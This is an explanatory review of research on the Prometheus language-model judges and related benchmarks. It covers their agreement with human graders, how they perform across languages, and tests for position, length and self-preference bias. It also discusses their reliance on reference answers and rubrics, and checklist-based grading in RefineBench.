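Prometheus-2-8x7B's correlation with human scores is 0.126 below GPT-4-1106's, almost exactly the same gap as on FLASK, which has different questions and graders. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues report that judge training raised the base model's correlation from 0.322 to 0.472 on the questions outside the multilingual category.

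The BGB version of Prometheus 2, which was trained further on feedback from GPT-4-1106, agreed with people almost as closely as GPT-4-1106 did. When Kim and colleagues ran it three times per response and combined the scores, its correlation rose to 0.607. That is higher than GPT-4-1106's, but the closed judges had only one run per response. BGB presumably stands for BiGGen Bench, and if the extra training used material from the benchmark, these results are in-domain. The original Prometheus 2's result is therefore a safer guide to how well an open judge would do on an unfamiliar task. A majority vote of all five judges reached a correlation of 0.627, hardly better than GPT-4-Turbo alone.

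Kim and colleagues recruited 102 people online as human graders and gave them a trial set to score. Only those whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.6 with GPT-4-1106's qualified, and 27 people went on to the main study. This requirement screens out careless graders, but also careful ones who disagree with GPT-4, so it probably inflates these figures for GPT-4 and for judges trained on its feedback.

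The multilingual questions allow a rough check, because the native speakers who wrote them also graded the responses, apparently without that filter. GPT-4-1106's correlation on these questions was 0.583, close to its average of 0.597. The filter may not have made much difference, although the questions and graders also differed.

Writing a specific rubric for each question seems to be worth the effort. Kim and colleagues regraded the responses with a single general rubric and with FLASK's 12 broad ones. For both judges, BGB and GPT-4-Turbo, the question-specific rubrics gave the best agreement with people. BGB with these rubrics agreed with people more than GPT-4-Turbo did with the general one. FLASK's rubrics gave the worst agreement, possibly because FLASK's creators had matched each rubric to questions it suited.

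### Judging in other languages

The first two Prometheus papers used English training data. In *MM-Eval*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested 12 evaluators, including Prometheus 2, on 4,981 pairs of responses in 18 languages. The larger Prometheus 2 model chose correctly in 68.4% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4. An open reward model, which outputs only a number, did best at 76.2%.

But most of those pairs don't measure agreement with people. For example, one response solves a maths problem correctly and the other doesn't, or one slips into another language halfway through. Only the 444 chat pairs, in seven languages, use human preferences. Prometheus-2-8x7B came first on these with 74.8%, one pair ahead of GPT-4o-mini and about two points ahead of GPT-4. The seven don't include any language with little text online.

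The results for rarer languages are much worse. Son and colleagues took reading-comprehension exercises with human translations in 122 languages and made a nonsensical version of each by shuffling the passages, questions and answers. A fair judge would score the same exercise equally in every language. They measured this with a consistency index:

index = average over languages of (score gap in that language ÷ largest score gap in any language)

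The score gap is the average score for the intact exercises minus the average for the shuffled ones. If the gap is 4 points in English, 2 in a second language and 1 in a third, the index is (4/4 + 2/4 + 1/4) ÷ 3, or about 0.58. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1. The closed judges scored near or above 0.8, while the open judges generally scored no higher than about 0.6.

Prometheus-2-8x7B's feedback explains some of the difference. The model gave one intact exercise a 5 in English, with feedback that the question was directly related to the content, but a 1 in Malayalam because the question was supposedly "disconnected from the passage". It gave a shuffled exercise a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, with feedback that the passage supported the question well. Good agreement with people in English or Spanish is therefore no reason to trust the judge in Amharic.

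In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with new judges of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They kept the Prometheus 2 format but added training examples in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, along with graded translations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new material because its text in these languages was more fluent than GPT-4's.

One test in the table, LitEval, compares the judges with people. The judges score translations of book excerpts without a reference translation, and the figures are rank correlations with human rankings. In M-RewardBench, a test translated from English, the judge picks the better of two answers.

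| Judge | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | LitEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 64.3% | 75.2% | 0.319 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no judge training | 68.2% | 80.8% | 0.311 |
| M-Prometheus-3B | 63.8% | 68.3% | 0.408 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 77.3% | 79.5% | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 85.8% | 0.394 |

Prometheus 2's MM-Eval figure is lower here than in the original study because Pombal and colleagues give each language equal weight. M-Prometheus-14B beat GPT-4o on MM-Eval and agreed better with people on literary translation, as did the 3-billion-parameter version. On M-RewardBench, though, M-Prometheus-14B was slightly worse than the general model it came from and much worse than GPT-4o.

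The gain on book translations seems to come mostly from training on graded translations. In trials with the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation on LitEval was 0.422 after adding graded translations to the training data and 0.337 after adding general examples in the five new languages. With three new languages, the correlation was 0.316 when Claude wrote the general examples directly in each language and 0.222 when they were translated.

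## What weaknesses does Kim acknowledge, and how well were they tested?

Kim and co-authors acknowledge most of the known weaknesses of language-model judges, but they tested some much better than others. They measured how much a judge depends on a reference answer. Their checks for length bias could easily miss it, and neither Prometheus paper reports a direct test of position bias or self-preference.

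### Position bias

In *Prometheus*, Kim and colleagues ruled out position bias because that judge did only direct assessment. *Prometheus 2* added pairwise ranking, which made position bias possible, so Kim and colleagues balanced the training data, with "A" as the right answer for 100,000 pairs and "B" for the other 100,000. Unbalanced data can train a model to default to the more common letter when the choice is close. Balancing prevents that, but the base model may already have favoured one position.

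The direct test for position bias is to show the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, and count how often the verdict changes. Overall accuracy can't replace this test. On MT Bench, the larger Prometheus 2 model chose the response that people preferred in 72% of pairs. If the preferred response came first in half of them, that 72% could be an average of 90% when it came first and 54% when it came second.

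Kim and colleagues report two other consistency checks. One is transitivity, which fails when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. On data from the same source as their training pairs, the smaller Prometheus 2 model passed 97.6% of the time and the larger one nearly as often, compared with 87% and 90% for their respective base models. But a judge with extreme position bias can also pass this test. If it always picks the response shown first, and the pairs appear as A and B, B and C, then A and C, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, which is transitive.

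The other check measures how much less accurate a judge is when it scores two responses separately instead of comparing them. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT Bench human judgments | Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 4.1 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 7.2 | 11.9 | 28.9 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 10.0 | 15.0 | 21.9 |
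| Auto-J | 29.0 | 21.0 | 29.2 |

Kim and colleagues interpret Prometheus 2's small gaps between the two formats as a sign of robustness. Position bias could affect the gap, since separate scores can't depend on which response comes first, but tied scores and the difficulty of grading without a comparison also affect it. A small gap can also mean that a judge is mediocre in both formats. On HHH Alignment, Prometheus-2-7B has the smallest gap and the lowest pairwise accuracy of the five judges. Users who need protection from position bias can run both orders and accept only verdicts that agree, which doubles the number of judgments.

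### Length bias

Earlier studies had found that judges tend to score longer responses higher. To even out the lengths in the first Prometheus's training data, Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to write each response with as many sentences as the reference answer. At every score, most responses were about 200 tokens (word pieces) long.

Kim and colleagues then plotted response length against the scores that Prometheus and GPT-4 gave on Feedback Bench and Vicuna Bench, and found no tendency to favour longer responses. The Feedback Bench plot is weak evidence because GPT-4 had written those responses to matching lengths. Vicuna Bench is a better test because it has ordinary chatbot answers. But Kim and colleagues note that neither set included adversarial examples, such as answers padded to look more thorough, and they leave the question to future work.

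In a much larger check, *The BiGGen Bench* reports a correlation of 0.05 between score and response length across 78,795 scores from GPT-4-Turbo. On the fitted line, length rises from about 352 tokens at a score of 1 to about 402 at a score of 5. The paper also gives an R², the share of variation that a straight line explains, of 0.049, which can't be right because R² should be the square of the correlation, or 0.0025. The reported *p*-value fits a correlation of about 0.05, so the R² is probably a misprint and the relationship is weak.

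Kim and colleagues call the near-zero correlation between length and score strong evidence of robustness against length bias, which goes too far. If the longer responses in the sample were slightly worse on average, perhaps because weak models produce wordy answers, a judge that rewarded length could cancel out this difference and leave a correlation near zero. A better test would add empty sentences to an answer and see whether its score rises, or check whether the judge rates long answers more generously than people do. Kim and colleagues ran no further experiments because of the cost.

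The result also comes from a closed judge, so it doesn't show how Prometheus would treat a padded answer, particularly in pairwise ranking, where the judge sees a long answer beside a short one.

### Self-preference

In *The BiGGen Bench*, Kim and colleagues name self-preference as a risk and say they used five judges to reduce it, but they don't estimate its size. Two of the five judges are versions of GPT-4 and two are Prometheus models trained on GPT-4's feedback, so if GPT-4 is too generous to text like its own, all four may share that bias.

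By GPT-4-Turbo's scores, the four best models overall were all versions of GPT-4, and Claude-3-Opus was fifth. GPT-4-Turbo ranked itself fourth, so it did not simply favour its own answers over all others. Across the 42 models tested by both, its results also had a correlation of 0.909 with LMSys Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by real users. This makes a large distortion unlikely, but with so many models of such different quality, moving one family up a place or two would barely change the correlation.

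Measuring self-preference requires human scores for the same responses:

self-preference = (judge's average for its own responses − judge's average for others) − (people's average for the judge's responses − people's average for others)

If a judge gives its own responses 4.5 and others 3.7, while people give them 4.2 and 3.7, the judge's gap is 0.8 points and the human gap is 0.5. The self-preference is the difference between those gaps, or 0.3 points.

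Some of the data for such a test already existed. Outside the multilingual category, the BiGGen Bench's human scores cover four models, including Mixtral-8x7B, the base model of the larger Prometheus 2. Comparing those scores with the judge's would show whether it is lenient towards its base model. The human judgments for MT Bench include answers by GPT-4, so the pairs on which Prometheus 2 disagreed with people would show whether it tended to favour GPT-4's answers.

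There is good reason to suspect that the judge favors GPT-4's style. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reference answers for training, they told it that these should "look like how a well-prompted GPT-4 would normally answer". Every training example presented such an answer as deserving a 5. GPT-4 also wrote the responses that scored 1 to 4, so its style alone did not earn a high score. But the judge learned to compare responses with GPT-4's best work. If the user's reference answer also comes from GPT-4, as it did for Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, a response in GPT-4's style will resemble it more than an equally good response in another style.

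More training on GPT-4's feedback seems to pass GPT-4's particular standards on to the judge. Kim and colleagues compared Prometheus-2-8x7B with the further-trained BGB version. On Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK, the correlation with GPT-4-1106's scores rose by 0.09 to 0.11, while the correlation with Claude-3-Opus's scores changed by less than 0.02. Agreement with people on FLASK also rose, from 0.555 to 0.649, so what the judge learned from GPT-4 was useful. A judge can share GPT-4's standards without favouring GPT-4's text, but any favouritism in the feedback could also pass to the judge.

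A related bias can come from the benchmark itself. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models get inflated results on benchmarks they wrote themselves, partly because of the questions' subjects and style and partly because of wrong answer labels. GPT-4 wrote about half of the BiGGen Bench's questions, which may have helped the GPT-4 models at the top of its ranking. A simple check would be to compare those models' lead on the GPT-4-written questions with their lead on the human-written ones.

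### Dependence on rubrics and reference answers

This is the weakness that Kim and co-authors tested best. One BiGGen Bench problem is to find the product of three positive whole numbers whose squares add up to 560. The numbers are 4, 12 and 20, so the answer is 960. Kim and colleagues supply a reference answer so that the judge doesn't have to solve the problem, only check whether the response reaches 960. The rubric's criterion is whether the solution repeatedly substitutes variables to reduce the 560.

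On Vicuna Bench, removing either the reference answers or the rubrics cut the correlation with GPT-4 by about 0.1 for the smaller of the first Prometheus models. On the in-domain test, with rubrics the judge had seen in training, the correlation fell from 0.860 to 0.642 without reference answers, but only to 0.837 without rubrics. The drop without rubrics was probably small because GPT-4 had written each question to suit its rubric, so the judge could often guess what mattered. When the rubrics were unfamiliar, removing them lowered the correlation more, from 0.847 to 0.745.

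For *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues repeated the reference test against human scores. The BiGGen Bench figures leave out its multilingual questions.

| Judge | FLASK, with reference | FLASK, without | BiGGen Bench, with reference | BiGGen Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.403 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.555 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.599 | 0.554 |

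On FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 model lost about a quarter of its correlation with human judgments, and GPT-4-1106 lost about a tenth. On the BiGGen Bench, the two models lost almost equal amounts. The rubrics may explain this difference between the benchmarks. FLASK's rubrics are broad, while those in the BiGGen Bench often contain part of the answer, as in the problem above.

Training seems to create much of this dependence on reference answers. Without judge training, Mixtral-8x7B's correlation on the BiGGen Bench was 0.322 with reference answers and 0.320 without them, so it hardly used them. Kim and colleagues conclude that training teaches a judge to base its verdict on the reference. Training also helps in other ways, since Prometheus-2-8x7B did better without references than Mixtral, its base model, did with them.

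A judge that relies on the reference answer is also vulnerable to mistakes in it. These experiments tested removing the reference but not replacing it with a wrong one, so they can't show how much damage a mistake would do. Such mistakes matter most for hard questions, where users are more likely to get the reference wrong.

### Unfamiliar material

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on how well judges generalize may be insufficient. They relied partly on a check from the first Prometheus paper, which used ROUGE to compare random pairs of training and test rubrics and found little overlap. But ROUGE can miss rubrics with the same meaning but different wording, which matters because GPT-4 wrote some of the training rubrics by paraphrasing others.

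The BGB judge has a more serious overlap between its training and test data. Kim and colleagues trained it on 50,490 GPT-4-1106 judgements of answers to the BiGGen Bench's questions, so its close agreement with people on that benchmark is partly an in-domain result. Their list of training material also includes three of the four models whose answers people scored (Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct), although they say all four were left out. If the list is right, the judge had already been trained on GPT-4's verdicts on many of the answers used to test it. Its gain on FLASK is better evidence, because that benchmark was not part of the extra training.

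### Harsh feedback

Annotators found the first Prometheus model's feedback too critical compared with both GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be biased against optimistic assessments in general. They suggest that a model trained only to evaluate learns to look for faults. This could help a developer who wants to find weaknesses, but would be less useful to one who needs a fair overall verdict.

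Prometheus's feedback can seem harsh even when its score is not low. In one example, the question was why someone might shop at a small local business even if it charges more than a chain store, and the rubric called for a balanced view. GPT-4 and Prometheus both gave the response a 4, but annotators marked Prometheus's feedback as overly critical because it called for more detail on several points.

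Correlation can't show whether the judge's scores are too low, but comparing its average score with the human average would. The scores in its training data averaged 3, while ordinary chatbot answers often earn 4s and 5s, so the judge might score those answers too strictly.

### Fixed formats and checklists

Kim and colleagues point out that users may want formats that Prometheus 2 was not trained for, such as a score out of 10, a ranking of five responses or a checklist. They suggest training a judge for each new format and merging the weights, but did not try this.

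Kim's later work uses checklists, though with a closed model as the judge. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can improve their own answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should contain. Some questions came from the institutions that set the problems, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted most of them from reference answers, and the researchers then revised the drafts. The judge, GPT-4.1, answers each question.

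A checklist makes a verdict easier to inspect than a score such as 3, because the user can see which requirement the answer missed. Lee and colleagues asked six experts with doctorates to review 854 of the checklist questions, and the experts found 96.1% appropriate. This supports the checklists, but GPT-4.1 could still answer an appropriate question wrongly.

Such mistakes add up, because an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. If the judge wrongly rejects each item with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, a perfect answer with *N* items passes with probability

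(1 − *e*)ᴺ

With ten items, about 18% of perfect answers would fail at an error rate of 2%, and about 40% would fail at 5%.

Self-preference is possible here too. GPT-4.1 helped write the checklists, graded the answers and was one of the 34 models tested. It passed 23.4% of problems on its first attempt, behind only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 (18.7%). That ranking may be accurate, but human grading of a sample would be needed to rule out self-preference.

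The main result is that models revised their own work much better when they were given the criteria for assessing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5% of problems at first and 31.3% after four rounds of revision without guidance. When Lee and colleagues showed it the full checklist, without saying which items it had failed, it reached 75.8%. Telling models which items they had failed helped even more, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. The models of 2025 could often fix faults when given the criteria, but were poor at finding them unaided. The guided results may be somewhat inflated, since a model could keep rewording an answer until GPT-4.1 passed it.

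### Longer reasoning and human checks

Another approach is to make the judge better at solving the problem. In 2025, Kim, Ian Wu, Jinu Lee and others posted *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators*, which is about judges that reason at length before they grade. A process evaluator assesses each step of a solution. For the problem about 560, it would check each substitution and could catch a response that reached 960 by luck. A judge that can work through the problem this way should also have less need for a reference answer. Longer reasoning is not an obvious remedy for position bias or self-preference, which would still need their own tests.

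In *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues call it crucial to combine language-model judges with human evaluation, and note that agreement with people or with GPT-4 only indirectly measures a judge's ability. *The BiGGen Bench* advises users to read the feedback and check the scores for at least a small part of the test. If 5% of a judge's verdicts are badly wrong, even a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them, though the person checking still has to recognize the mistake.
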